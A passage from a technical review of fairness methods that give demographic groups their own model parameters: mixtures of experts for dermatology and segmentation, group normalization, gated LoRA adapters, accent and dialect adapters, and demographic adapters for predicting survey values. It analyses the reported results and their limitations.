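Suppose light-skin images outnumber dark-skin ones two to one, and the router is 80% confident that an image shows light skin. The dark-skin expert still receives that image one time in three. Gradient isolation is therefore incomplete by design, and a small group's expert also trains on examples from a larger group, much as in Dwork and colleagues' decoupled classifiers. The router uses the image alone, so the model needs group labels only during training.

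The researchers used two public image collections. They divided Fitzpatrick-17k, which has 16,577 images of 114 skin conditions, into lighter and darker skin. They divided ISIC 2019, which has 25,331 images in eight diagnostic categories, at age 55. The networks were ResNet-18 and VGG-11, fairly small conventional models rather than foundation models. The table gives F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of actual cases it finds).

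| Test | Method | F1 by group | F1 gap | Recall gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin tone | Pooled network | Dark 0.490, light 0.449 | 0.041 | 0.043 |
| | Separate final classifiers | Dark 0.492, light 0.459 | 0.033 | 0.043 |
| | Separate normalization (FairAdaBN) | Dark 0.469, light 0.435 | 0.034 | 0.052 |
| | Group experts | Dark 0.522, light 0.486 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| Age | Pooled network | Younger 0.687, older 0.766 | 0.080 | 0.074 |
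| | Separate final classifiers | Younger 0.689, older 0.766 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| | Separate normalization (FairAdaBN) | Younger 0.663, older 0.748 | 0.086 | 0.053 |
| | Group experts | Younger 0.725, older 0.788 | 0.063 | 0.051 |

The group experts raised F1 by 0.022 to 0.038 for all four groups, so they did not narrow gaps by lowering any group's F1. The age gap narrowed in both F1 and recall. For skin tone, the F1 gap hardly changed and the recall gap widened, because recall rose more for dark skin, where the pooled network's recall was already higher. Separating only the final classifier by group gave a slightly smaller F1 gap for skin tone with far fewer separate parameters, but raised F1 much less.

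It is unclear how much of the gain comes from having group-specific experts. Two experts per layer roughly double the size of the convolutional part of the network, and this extra size alone might explain the improvement. A conference reviewer therefore asked Xu and colleagues to compare their model with a larger pooled network or an ordinary mixture of experts. They replied that submission rules prevented them from adding experiments. They also said that training takes more computation but diagnosis takes about the same amount, since only one expert runs for each image. The reviewer also warned that the ISIC collections contain many duplicate images, and that F1 depends on how common a disease is, so groups with different disease rates can have different F1 scores even when the model works equally well for them.

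The only published ablation varies how many layers have experts. Performance improved as the researchers added experts to more layers, and the deeper layers mattered most. *Fairness Without Sacrificing Accuracy in Skin AI* summarizes the team's later work on fully separate models for skin disease.

### Separate normalization for each group

A whole expert per group is a large amount of separate machinery. Fair Identity Normalization, which Harvard researchers introduced for glaucoma detection, separates only a shift and a scale. It takes the features z that the network has extracted from an image and computes

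z′ = (z − μ_g) / σ_g

where μ_g and σ_g are trainable values for the patient's group g, one of each per feature. With 768 features, each group has 1,536 values of its own, compared with 18,432 in a rank-12 LoRA adapter for a single 768 × 768 matrix. Only group g's examples update μ_g and σ_g, while all groups still update the rest of the network.

The disparities this can repair depend on which of the two values differs between groups. If only μ_g differs and a linear classifier follows the normalization, every score in a group moves by the same amount, which is equivalent to giving the group its own decision threshold. That might be enough for the X-ray error rates that Lotfinia and colleagues measured, but it can't change a group's AUC.

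Separate scales can also reverse how two patients rank. For example, if a classifier adds two features, patients with features (3, 0) and (1, 1) score 3 and 2. Dividing the first feature by 3 changes the scores to 1 and about 1.33. A negative scaling value in FairLoRA can make a feature count as evidence *for* disease in one group and *against* it in another, but normalization can't do this as long as its scales are positive.

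FairAdaBN, a related method, gives each group its own batch normalization. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, who developed a competing method, its F1 was lower than the pooled network's for all four groups. The skin-tone gap in F1 shrank from 0.041 to 0.034 only through levelling down, as F1 fell more for dark skin than for light skin. FairAdaBN may also suffer when batches contain few members of a group, a problem that learned values of μ_g and σ_g avoid.

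### Shared experts with a router for each group

The opposite arrangement shares the experts but gives each group its own router. *Distribution-aware Fairness Learning in Medical Image Segmentation From A Control-Theoretic Perspective* (Oh, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces one version, called dMoE. It has eight shared experts, and the patient's group label selects the router. The router picks two experts for each image patch, and the model adds their weighted outputs to its existing features. "Control-theoretic" in the title refers to an analogy with machines that switch between control modes as conditions change.

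With 768 features, a router has two 768 × 8 matrices, or 12,288 values in total. One matrix is for the scores, and the other is for random noise that varies the choice of experts. Like FairLoRA, dMoE has small group-specific parts that control much larger shared ones. If two groups' routers select the same experts, the groups can interfere with each other just as they would in a pooled model.

The task was segmentation, which means outlining a structure in an image. The usual measure is the Dice score, twice the area where the model's outline and the doctor's overlap, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect outline scores 1. Oh and colleagues included an ordinary mixture of experts with one router for everyone, which is the comparison missing from the skin study. These are the Dice scores for two parts of the optic nerve head, the rim and the cup, in photographs of 169 Asian, 299 Black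 and 1,532 White patients:

| Structure | Model | Asian | Black | White | Accuracy gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rim | No experts | 0.746 | 0.731 | 0.811 | 0.080 |
| | One router for all | 0.760 | 0.763 | 0.817 | 0.057 |
| | One router per group | 0.769 | 0.776 | 0.825 | 0.056 |
| Cup | No experts | 0.827 | 0.849 | 0.850 | 0.023 |
| | One router for all | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.015 |
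| | One router per group | 0.844 | 0.851 | 0.866 | 0.022 |

Nearly all of the narrowing came from adding experts, which did not use race. Group-specific routers then raised most scores by about 0.01, but left the rim gap unchanged and widened the cup gap. On skin-lesion photographs grouped by age, the worst-served group, people aged 80 and over, had a Dice score of 0.864 with either kind of router.

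Group routers looked more useful for planning radiotherapy for prostate cancer, where the groups were tumour stages. For the 12 patients at the most advanced stage, T4, Dice was 0.682 with one router and 0.767 with a router per stage. For stage T1 it rose from 0.658 to 0.828, but T1 contained a single patient. The equity-scaled Dice score, which uses the same formula as ES-AUC, still fell from 0.584 to 0.546, because that patient's score had moved far above the overall score. Leaving T1 out of the sum of distances gives about 0.60 for both models.

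#### Routing or a different loss?

Tian, Park and colleagues (2026), in *DuetMoE*, combined group routers with protection for the worst-served patients inside each group. The version for images without clinical records, DuetMoE+, has the same architecture as dMoE but a different training loss. For each group, it increases the weight of patients with high losses, within a limit ρ on how far the weights may depart from equal ones. When ρ is small, the group's loss is approximately

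mean loss + √(2ρ) × standard deviation of the losses

With ρ = 0.1, the training objective assigns a loss of about 0.245 to a group with a mean loss of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10. It sums these losses across groups, so a group of 100 has the same weight as a group of 1,000.

The ablation separates the routers from the loss. The figures are Dice scores for the worst-served group.

| Test | Group routers only | New loss only | Both |
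| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race, rim | 0.769 | 0.774 | 0.780 |
| Race, cup | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Tumour stage | 0.586 | 0.515 | 0.621 |

For race, changing the loss helped the worst-served group slightly more than separating the routers did, but for tumour stage the routers mattered far more. A plausible explanation, from *To Split or Not to Split*, is that separation helps when similar images have different correct answers. The edge of the optic cup is in the same place whatever the patient's race. But the area that doctors choose to irradiate tends to expand as a tumour advances, and it depends on treatment decisions that the scan may not show. By this reasoning, tumour stage is an easier test for group-specific parameters than most demographic attributes, so success with it is only weak evidence that they would help with race.

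The loss gives each group equal weight and difficult patients extra weight. In a separate test on race, Tian and colleagues varied ρ from 0.01 to 0.25, and the worst group's mean Dice for the rim stayed between 0.766 and 0.777. At 0.01 the emphasis on difficult patients is slight, so equal weighting may explain much of the improvement in group averages. (At ρ = 0.5, training failed, with an overall Dice of 0.059.) The benefit for difficult patients is easier to see among the worst-scoring tenth of patients in each group, where average cup Dice was higher than with dMoE by 8.4 points for Black patients, 6.5 for Asian patients and 1.4 for White patients.

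The full DuetMoE also reads each patient's clinical record, which a language model converts into vectors that influence the choice of experts and the experts' inputs. With hospitals as the groups, the gap between the best- and worst-served in radiotherapy planning was 0.061, compared with 0.088 for the strongest earlier model, and the worst-served hospital's score rose from 0.698 to 0.723. In prostate cancer detection, DuetMoE had the best overall score but did badly at the hospital that every model served worst. With the threshold set for 90% specificity, it found about 4 of the 22 cancers there, while dMoE found 7 and a network with no experts found 8. A better average can thus come with a loss for the group already behind, though these counts are very small.

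### Routing by prototype

DuetMoE and dMoE both need a group label for every new patient. *Fair-FedMOE* instead sends each image to the group-specific expert whose prototype, a learned vector representing a typical example, best matches the image's features. *Fair-FedMOE* describes this as learning without interference between groups, but that depends on each image reaching the right group's expert. If a Black patient's image best matches the prototype for White patients, the White patients' expert will train on it or diagnose it. Parameters outside the experts need separate protection against interference.

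*Fair-FedMOE* is designed for one-shot federated learning, in which hospitals send their trained models to the server only once. Models that have never exchanged updates can diverge widely, so merging them may combine incompatible parameters, as Poudel and colleagues found with separately averaged LoRA matrices. *Fair-FedMOE* sets separate merging weights for each hospital, based on how similar its prototypes are to those of other hospitals. An expert can then draw mostly on other hospitals' experts that learned from similar patients.

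*Fair-FedMOE* reports consistent fairness gains with no loss of accuracy across several retinal datasets and diseases, using both retinal and general-purpose foundation models. Its worst-group score, RES-AUC, is based on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of judging an arrangement by how the worst-off fare. Such a score can depend on the number of groups, because the lowest of ten noisy AUCs will usually be lower than the lowest of three, even if the model serves all the groups equally well.

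### An adapter that switches on for some people

A gated adapter is a simpler case, with one expert that is either on or off. In Zhou, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *FairNet*, a small detector reads the model's internal features and estimates the probability p(x) that an input belongs to a minority group. If this exceeds a threshold τ, the model adds a LoRA correction to its weights:

W + BA if p(x) > τ, and W otherwise

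The majority keeps the original model, apart from people whom the detector flags by mistake.

The correction trains with a contrastive loss, which pulls some representations together and pushes others apart. For a minority example, the target is the average representation of majority examples with the same correct answer, and the loss also pushes the example away from the average for a different answer:

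loss = max(0, distance to same answer − distance to different answer + margin)

If an example is 2.0 from the right average and 2.5 from the wrong one, and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.5. The loss reaches zero once the example is at least 1 closer to the right average. Unlike the other methods in this section, this method makes the majority's representation the standard for everyone. That suits groups that share the same rule but could be harmful where the right answers differ between groups.

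#### How good the detector has to be

Zhou and colleagues derive a condition for overall accuracy not to fall. Let p be the minority's share of the population. Let TPR be the share of minority members whom the detector flags and FPR the share of majority members whom it flags wrongly. (These rates describe the detector, not the diagnosis.) If the correction helps the minority when it is always on, overall accuracy holds up as long as

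TPR / FPR ≥ [(1 − p) / p] × [majority's loss / minority's gain]

where the loss and gain are the changes in accuracy from applying the correction to everyone in the group.

Suppose the correction would raise minority accuracy by 8 points and lower majority accuracy by 2. The table shows how the minority's share and the detector's quality change the outcome.

| Minority share | TPR | FPR | TPR / FPR | Ratio needed | Change in overall accuracy |
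| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 9.0 | 2.25 | +0.54 points |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 2.25 | −0.18 points |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 9.0 | 24.75 | −0.13 points |

Rarer groups need a more accurate detector, because even with a low false positive rate it then flags many more majority members than there are people in the minority. The condition also protects only the overall average. In the first row the majority still loses 0.2 points, so the condition is weaker than Ustun and colleagues' requirement that no group do worse. The derivation also treats flagged people as typical of their group. In practice, the detector probably flags majority members who look unusual, and the correction could affect them differently.

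#### Results and ablations

Most of FairNet's tests did not use demographic groups. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model predicted whether a person was male, and the "group" was whether the person had blond hair. Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.9% to 88.2% when the model knew each person's group, while overall accuracy went from 95.8% to 95.9%. Varying the threshold, with a detector in place of known groups, shows what the gate contributes:

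| Threshold τ | Minority flagged | Majority flagged | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (always on) | 100% | 100% | 94.1 | 87.1 |
| 0.5 | 94.1% | 3.5% | 95.9 | 86.2 |
| 0.8 | 62.9% | 1.5% | 96.0 | 82.1 |
| 1 (always off) | 0% | 0% | 95.8 | 77.9 |

The worst-served group did slightly better when everybody shared the adapter than when the gate restricted the correction to the minority. The gate benefited everyone else, because they avoided a correction they didn't need.

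Another ablation comes close to testing an ordinary group-specific adapter. With known groups, Zhou and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with the usual classification loss, which leaves a LoRA adapter that only the minority uses. Worst-group accuracy was 81.7%, 3.8 points above the original model's. The contrastive loss added another 6.5 points, so the choice of loss mattered more than having a separate adapter.

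The demographic test used HateXplain, a set of social media posts labelled for hate speech and grouped by the people they were about. With BERT, a standard language model, a correction for posts about African Americans lowered the equalized odds difference for race from 20.1 to 11.2 points. Adding a second correction, for posts about women, lowered the difference for gender from 12.6 to 8.2 and the difference for race to 9.8. Overall accuracy stayed near 80%. The results don't include accuracy for each group, so the differences may have shrunk partly because the model got worse for some groups.

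### Is routing by group a remedy or a source of bias?

Hwang argues in *Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization* (August 2026) that experts can create unfairness when the router learns to separate groups. If one group dominates the data, the router learns mostly from that group and may send each group mostly to a few experts, leaving the other experts underused. Hwang calls this "routing-induced bias".

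The proposed remedy has two parts. The first gives each example a weight inversely proportional to the number of examples with the same group and label. The second rewards entropy in the router's weights:

H(g) = −Σ g_i log g_i

Entropy is highest when every expert has the same weight. The entropy term doesn't use group labels, so it discourages any specialization, including by disease or image quality.

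The entropy reward works directly against the mutual information reward in the skin experts. If the router sees only the image, then with n experts

I(C; E) ≤ log n − average H(g)

With four experts, log n is about 1.39, so if the average entropy is 1.30, the mutual information between group and expert can't exceed 0.09, however different the groups are. *Fair-MoE*, which detects glaucoma from eye images and clinical notes, also discourages routing by group. It penalizes differences between the variance of each expert's weights within a group and the variance of those weights across the whole dataset. The dataset-wide variance includes any difference between the groups' average weights, so the penalty grows as groups favour different experts. *Fair-MoE* reports better fairness and accuracy for race, gender, ethnicity and language.

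Hwang's ablation gives little evidence that routing was the main problem. The task was to predict whether annotators had called a CelebA face attractive, and the groups were men and women. The equalized odds figure below is the average accuracy gap between the two groups among faces with the same label.

| Model | Equalized odds gap | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, no experts | 27.8 | 79.6 |
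| Ordinary mixture of experts | 13.3 | 81.0 |
| With reweighting | 4.2 | 79.6 |
| With reweighting and the entropy reward | 4.1 | 80.0 |

After the experts were in place, the gap fell by 9.2 points, and reweighting accounts for 9.1 of them. Hwang says that reweighting alone leaves concentrated routing uncontrolled. If so, the gap nearly closed while concentrated routing, its supposed cause, remained. The ordinary mixture of experts also had less than half the gap of the network without experts, although its gap between younger and older people was larger, at 22.4 compared with 16.8. Average router weights differed between groups before the remedy and were more even after it, but this change in routing may not be what made the predictions fairer.

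The two papers also report different behavior for routers that are not rewarded for separating groups. Xu and colleagues say that such a router assigns images almost evenly, while Hwang found strong differences between groups. Both could be right about their own models. Hwang's router works on the final features, after the network has extracted most of what it can about a face. Xu and colleagues' skin model has a router in every layer, and even with a reward for separating the groups, the early layers did not favor the dark-skin expert for dark-skin images.

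Group membership also relates to the label differently in the two tasks. In the CelebA labels, sex is correlated with "attractive", and a model that relies on this correlation will misjudge people who don't fit it. Sending men and women to different experts makes the correlation easier to learn. In skin disease, age and sex can carry real information about which diagnosis is likely, and experts that use it may be more accurate. Both approaches correct for group imbalance. Xu and colleagues divide by group size in the router, and Hwang does so in the loss. Routing by group may be harmful mainly when nothing corrects for the majority group's larger size.

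The results don't directly contradict each other, since no one has tried both approaches on the same data. A fair test would train one mixture of experts three times on the same medical images, once with a reward for routing by group, once with a penalty for it, and once with neither. All three versions would need the same reweighting, because its large effect could otherwise hide the effect of routing.

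## What has been found with adapters for accents, dialects and cultural values?

Giving each accent its own adapter has lowered error rates for most accents, but mixing the adapters of several accents lowers them further. Dialect adapters have narrowed some performance gaps, mostly on artificial text. Adapters chosen by demographic profile reproduce survey answers better than shared ones, but this task inherently favours separate adapters because the right answer depends on who is answering.

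### One adapter per accent

Bagat, Illina and Vincent (2025), in *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition*, gave each accent a complete LoRA adapter of its own in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. They call the method MAS-LoRA. When training on a recording with accent j, an adapted layer uses

W = W0 + αB_jA_j

where α is a fixed scaling factor. Only accent j's adapter learns from the recording, so gradient isolation is exact for these adapters. The best versions used them only in the encoder, which processes the sound. The decoder, which writes the text, had one LoRA adapter for all accents, so accents could still interfere there.

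When the system knows a speaker's accent, it can mix that accent's adapter with the others:

W = W0 + (1/β) αB_jA_j + [(1 − 1/β)/(n − 1)] Σ αB_iA_i

The sum covers the other accents, and n is the number of accents, here six. Setting β to 1 uses only the speaker's own adapter, and setting it to 6 weights all six adapters equally. The system also weights them equally when the accent is unknown.

The data came from 24 people reading English aloud, four native speakers each of Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Spanish and Vietnamese. Each adapter learned from three speakers, and the test used new sentences from the fourth. Each speaker was the test speaker in turn. The table gives the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. MAS-LoRA uses equal weights here.

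| Version | Trained parameters | Non-native speech | Native speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper without fine-tuning | 0% | 13.77 | 5.78 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 12.21 | 7.90 |
| Shared LoRA, two matrices per attention layer | 0.73% | 12.32 | 6.32 |
| Shared LoRA, four matrices per attention layer | 1.44% | 13.48 | 7.16 |
| MAS-LoRA, two matrices | 1.91% | 11.77 | 5.81 |
| MAS-LoRA, four matrices | 3.76% | 11.77 | 5.95 |

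MAS-LoRA made significantly fewer errors than either shared adapter, and it hardly harmed Whisper's performance on native speech. It worked best at β = 2, which gives the speaker's own adapter half the weight and each of the other five a tenth. Using only the speaker's own adapter gave a higher error rate than mixing all six equally.

Each adapter's correction can be split into a part common to all accents and a part specific to one. The weights always add up to 1, so mixing the adapters keeps the common part at full strength and shrinks the specific parts. At β = 2, half of the part specific to the speaker's accent remains. With three training speakers per accent, some of that part probably reflects those three people rather than the accent, so shrinking it would help. This is the same partial sharing that worked best in the earlier example of estimating a group's average.

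Bagat and colleagues also think mixing helps by reducing overfitting. If so, some of MAS-LoRA's advantage may have little to do with accents, since averaging six adapters trained on random sixths of the data could also reduce overfitting. They did not test this. However, they found that using a speaker's known accent gave better results than weighting the adapters equally, so the accent-specific parts seem useful.

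These results are averages over the six accents, so they don't show whether the worst-served accent improved. Bagat and colleagues report error rates by accent only for a test that left one accent out of training. In that test, MAS-LoRA did about as well as a shared LoRA, and both had significantly lower error rates than plain Whisper for every accent except Hindi.

#### Error rates for nine accents

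Mu, Wei and colleagues (2025) report results for every accent in *Mixture of LoRA Experts with Multi-Modal and Multi-Granularity LLM Generative Error Correction*. They trained a language model to correct Whisper's transcripts using both the text and the audio, with about 1,450 hours of English speech in nine accents. They first trained the component that connects the audio to the language model on all accents, then froze it and trained a LoRA adapter for each accent. A final version, HDMoLE, also freezes the nine adapters and trains routers to mix them, with help from an accent-recognition model.

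| Accent | Hours of speech | Plain Whisper | One shared adapter | Own adapter | Mixed adapters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American | 639 | 6.84 | 3.52 | 3.08 | 2.60 |
| British | 251 | 2.02 | 1.38 | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| Indian | 184 | 7.19 | 4.56 | 3.98 | 3.35 |
| Canadian | 114 | 3.37 | 1.90 | 1.69 | 1.33 |
| German | 98 | 5.56 | 3.70 | 2.22 | 1.48 |
| Australian | 77 | 6.08 | 3.31 | 2.98 | 2.21 |
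| South African | 39 | 13.79 | 11.49 | 11.11 | 9.00 |
| Chinese | 22 | 6.04 | 4.34 | 4.39 | 3.90 |
| Japanese | 22 | 14.99 | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.34 |

Seven of the nine accents did better with their own adapters than with the shared one. The other two, Chinese and Japanese, had the least data, as one would expect if separate training hurts small groups most. Mixing the adapters then lowered the error rate for all nine, which agrees with the MAS-LoRA result.

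Separate adapters barely narrowed the gap between British and South African speakers, from 10.1 points to 9.9, while mixing reduced it to 8.2. These changes were measured on very little speech. The South African error rates are consistent with a test set of about 522 words, with 60 errors for the shared adapter, 58 for the separate one and 47 for the mixture. The German rates are consistent with about 270 words and 10, 6 and 4 errors, so the largest gain from separation, which was for German speakers, may reflect only four fewer word errors.

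### Dialect adapters

Work on dialects began with text models. *TADA* (Held, Ziems and Yang, 2023) trained one adapter for each English dialect, using 1,000 sentences in Standard American English, each paired with a version that a rule-based program had rewritten in the dialect. Training mainly minimizes the distance between the model's representations of the two sentences in each pair, with the standard sentence as the reference. Like FairNet, TADA therefore makes the majority's representation the target for everyone. Developers can then combine the dialect adapter with task adapters, which can be trained on standard English alone.

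On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the model averaged 83.5 in standard English. TADA raised its average from 74.7 to 77.5 for African American English and from 70.9 to 74.8 for Singaporean English, closing a little under a third of each gap with standard English. For Indian and Nigerian English, the average rose by only 0.3 and 0.4 points. About three quarters of the two larger gains came from one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical. This task is an awkward measure of fairness to dialect speakers because many sentences that break the rules of standard English are grammatical in a dialect.

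In *DADA*, Liu, Held and Yang (2023) argued that dialects don't fit neatly into fixed categories, since speakers use dialect features to different degrees and in different situations. They therefore trained nearly 200 adapters, each for a single feature, such as negative concord ("He don't have no camera"). Another layer learns to combine the adapters according to the sentence, so the parameters are tied to dialect features rather than to groups of people.

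Their test was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the figures are accuracy in percent:

| Dialect | No dialect training | One pooled adapter | Own adapter | DADA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appalachian | 83.70 | 85.68 | 86.23 | 86.00 |
| Chicano | 84.91 | 86.38 | 86.53 | 86.70 |
| Colloquial Singapore | 80.62 | 84.26 | 84.85 | 84.59 |
| Indian | 82.00 | 84.76 | 85.40 | 85.37 |
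| African American | 83.95 | 84.66 | 86.26 | 85.50 |
| Standard American | 86.57 | 86.73 | 86.57 | 87.16 |

Separate adapters beat the pooled adapter for all five dialects, by 1.6 points for African American English and by 0.15 to 0.64 points for the others. But most of the reduction in the accuracy gap came simply from training on dialect text. The gap fell from 5.95 points to 2.47 with the pooled adapter, 1.72 with separate adapters and 2.57 with DADA. The pooled adapter was also at a slight disadvantage, because its training text applied the rules of all the dialects at once, which no real speaker does. DADA added 192 million parameters to a 125-million-parameter model, while the pooled adapter added 1.5 million, so DADA's small lead over the pooled adapter could be due to its extra parameters.

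Rewriting a sentence in dialect doesn't change the right answer here, so in theory a flexible enough model should gain little from separate parameters for each dialect. The strong result for the pooled adapter is consistent with this.

#### From reading dialect to writing it

Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) write in *DiaLLM* that research on dialect adapters still focuses on understanding dialect, and that none of the work they review tested whether a model can write it. They tested this with whole models instead of adapters. They continued pretraining three language models on 18 varieties of English, then fine-tuned separate versions for Australian, Indian and Northern British English.

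Two people familiar with each variety compared answers from a fine-tuned version of one of the three models with answers from an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Excluding ties, they judged the fine-tuned version more dialectal in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English. Further training the models to prefer dialect visibly changed their writing but barely changed their scores on dialect benchmarks. Scores like TADA's and DADA's are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can answer people in their own variety.

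### CuMA: choosing adapters by demographic profile

In work on cultural values, the model has to predict how a person would answer a survey question, or to write a reply that the person would like. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUMA*, use eight LoRA adapters and a router that reads the person's profile. A separate, frozen language model turns a description such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand" into a vector e_d. The router joins this to the main model's current representation of the text, h, and scores the adapters:

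s = W_r [h, e_d]

For each token, which is a word or part of a word, the two highest-scoring adapters receive weights g_i that add up to 1, and the layer outputs

W0h + Σ g_i B_iA_ih

No adapter belongs to a particular country or religion. The router learns which profiles should share one.

#### The mean-collapse argument

Sun and colleagues argue that a model with shared parameters suffers "mean collapse" when groups disagree, giving a bland average that suits nobody. Their proof treats the model's prediction as a single bell curve. If two groups make up shares π1 and π2 of the data and their answers centre on μ1 and μ2, the curve that best fits everyone centres on

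μ = π1μ1 + π2μ2

Suppose the answers of two equal-sized groups centre on 2 and 8 on a ten-point scale, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best single bell curve for both groups centres on 5, where answers are only about 2% as common as they are at 2 or 8. Its standard deviation is about 3.2, more than three times that of either group.

The conclusion depends on the single curve. A language model that chooses among ten options can put half its probability on 2 and half on 8. If its prompt includes the person's profile, it can also predict 2 for one group and 8 for the other with the same parameters. The proof also assumes that the squared distance between groups, measured in standard deviations, is much larger than the number of dimensions in the model's representation. The two models in the experiments use 4,096 dimensions, so the groups would have to be far more than 64 standard deviations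 apart. Sun and colleagues don't check whether real cultural groups are that far apart, so mean collapse is better understood as a possible result of sharing parameters than as an inevitable one.

#### Results on value prediction

The main test used questions from the World Values Survey, which covers people's beliefs in many countries. The table shows accuracy and the earth mover's distance (EMD), which measures how far probability would have to move along the answer scale to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. A lower EMD is better.

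| Method | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 | EMD | Accuracy, Qwen3 | EMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profile in the prompt, no training | 37.06 | 0.311 | 34.92 | 0.286 |
| Shared LoRA | 34.30 | 0.254 | 40.06 | 0.270 |
| Full fine-tuning | 45.25 | 0.221 | 45.54 | 0.223 |
| HydraLoRA (router ignores the profile) | 46.50 | 0.235 | 45.36 | 0.279 |
| CuMA | 50.46 | 0.187 | 50.64 | 0.188 |

CuMA beat full fine-tuning by about five points on both models. The shared LoRA looks too weak to be a fair comparison, since on Llama it was less accurate than the model without fine-tuning, given a profile in its prompt. One possible reason is that the learning rate for Llama was a twentieth of the rate Cao and colleagues later used for LoRA on similar data.

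In an ablation on Qwen3 where the router did not use the profile, accuracy fell from 50.64% to 47.08%, still above full fine-tuning. EMD rose only from 0.188 to 0.197, so CuMA kept about three quarters of its improvement in EMD over full fine-tuning.

#### Was gradient isolation measured?

Sun and colleagues say that CuMA isolates conflicting gradients, but they infer this from its results and from which adapters it uses, without comparing the gradients of different groups. By design, the router picks two of the eight adapters for each token, and the other six get no update from processing that token. But the router can pick different adapters for each token, so a single example can update more than two. People in 65 countries also share the eight adapters, so many groups must train the same ones, and every example can update the router.

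Mixing all eight adapters for every input lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. This is indirect evidence for the interference explanation, but mixing also changes how the model computes its answers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect on gradients.

The other is how often different groups use the same adapters for the same question. The overlap was 76.4% for mathematics problems, where everyone needs the same answer, and 18.2% for questions about values, which suggests that the router separates people mainly when their answers differ. However, if two groups each picked two of the eight adapters at random for a token, they would share 25% of their picks on average, or about 18% if overlap is the number of adapters both groups use divided by the number either uses. So if Sun and colleagues counted overlap token by token, the separation on value questions is roughly what chance would produce.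 If they counted it over a whole question, chance overlap would be higher, and 18.2% would indicate real but incomplete separation.

Sun and colleagues also point to CuMA's more concentrated predictions as a sign that it avoids mean collapse. Concentration alone is weak evidence, because a model that confidently gives every member of a group the same answer would also make concentrated predictions.

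### A module for each demographic attribute

Cao and colleagues, whose survey method appeared earlier for its frozen shared adapter and orthogonality penalty, separate people by attribute instead of by group. Their system, PARADE, has one LoRA module for each value of eight attributes, such as "female", "rural" or "Kenya". For the World Values Survey this makes 106 modules, compared with more than 3.4 million adapters if every possible combination had its own. For a person with profile g, the model uses

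W = W0 + ΔW_task + Σ w_d ΔW_d,v

where ΔW_task is the frozen shared adapter, ΔW_d,v is the module for value v of attribute d, and w_d is a trainable weight for that attribute.

Each answer updates only the eight modules in the person's profile and the eight attribute weights. A woman in Kenya and a man in Kenya both train the Kenya module but train different sex modules. The modules are completely isolated from one another, but people's updates are not, because everyone updates the attribute weights and most people share some modules.

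Adding modules together makes sense if attributes are independent among people who give the same answer. Suppose half of all respondents agree with a statement, as do 60% of older people and 60% of rural people. If the assumption holds, being older and being rural each multiply the odds of agreeing by 1.5, so the odds for older rural people are 2.25, and about 69% of them agree. The assumption often fails, for example because religion depends heavily on country. Cao and colleagues use it only to motivate the design. Training the eight modules together lets them adjust to each other, but no separate module represents the effect of a combination of attributes.

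The training data came from 700 respondents, and the test used new people and new questions. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then EMD:

| Model | Shared LoRA | CuMA | Demographic modules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.1 / 0.288 | 46.6 / 0.248 | 48.4 / 0.172 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 46.8 / 0.318 | 47.9 / 0.234 | 48.9 / 0.176 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 47.9 / 0.306 | 49.4 / 0.208 | 47.7 / 0.131 |

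The modules matched the distribution of answers much better than either alternative, but accuracy hardly differed between methods. On Llama, CuMA was less accurate than a shared LoRA, although it had been more accurate in its original evaluation.

The shared LoRA did this without any information about the respondent, because its prompt contained only the question and the possible answers. That also explains much of its poor EMD. A model that can't distinguish respondents tends to give them all the same answer, which can't match a population that disagrees. The comparison therefore mixes the benefit of separate parameters with the benefit of information about the respondent. A shared adapter with the profile in its prompt would separate these two effects, but Cao and colleagues did not include one.

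Their ablations, on Ministral, leave the same question open:

| Version | Accuracy | EMD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 47.7 | 0.131 |
| Without the shared task adapter | 48.3 | 0.173 |
| With fixed attribute weights | 47.3 | 0.163 |
| Without the orthogonality penalty | 46.2 | 0.203 |
| Without the demographic modules | 27.0 | 0.540 |

The last row is weaker evidence for the modules than it looks, because removing them leaves an adapter trained on random answers, which was bound to do badly.

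### Why value prediction is an easier test than diagnosis

In value prediction, two people can answer the same question differently and both be right. *To Split or Not to Split* found the largest benefit from separate classifiers in this situation. To do well, a model needs information about the respondent, whether from separate parameters or from its prompt.

The correct diagnosis usually doesn't depend on the patient's group. A tumour on a scan is a tumour whatever the patient's race, for example, though haemoglobin thresholds differ for men and women. Speech recognition is similar, because the correct transcript doesn't depend on the speaker's accent, and the best results there came from mixing adapters across groups.

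The studies of values also don't measure whether separation narrows accuracy gaps. Sun and colleagues give CuMA's accuracy for nine cultural regions, from 48.0% in Catholic Europe to 53.8% in African and Islamic countries, but no regional figures for a shared model trained on the same data. Cao and colleagues give no results by group. So CuMA and PARADE could fit survey answers better overall while leaving the gap between groups unchanged or widening it.

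### The stereotyping objection

A model that answers according to someone's demographic profile may treat that person as a typical member of the group, and doing so can raise its accuracy. If 60% of a group agree with a statement, a model that predicts every member agrees is right 60% of the time. A model that predicts agreement for a random 60% of members matches the group's actual split of opinion but is right only 52% of the time.

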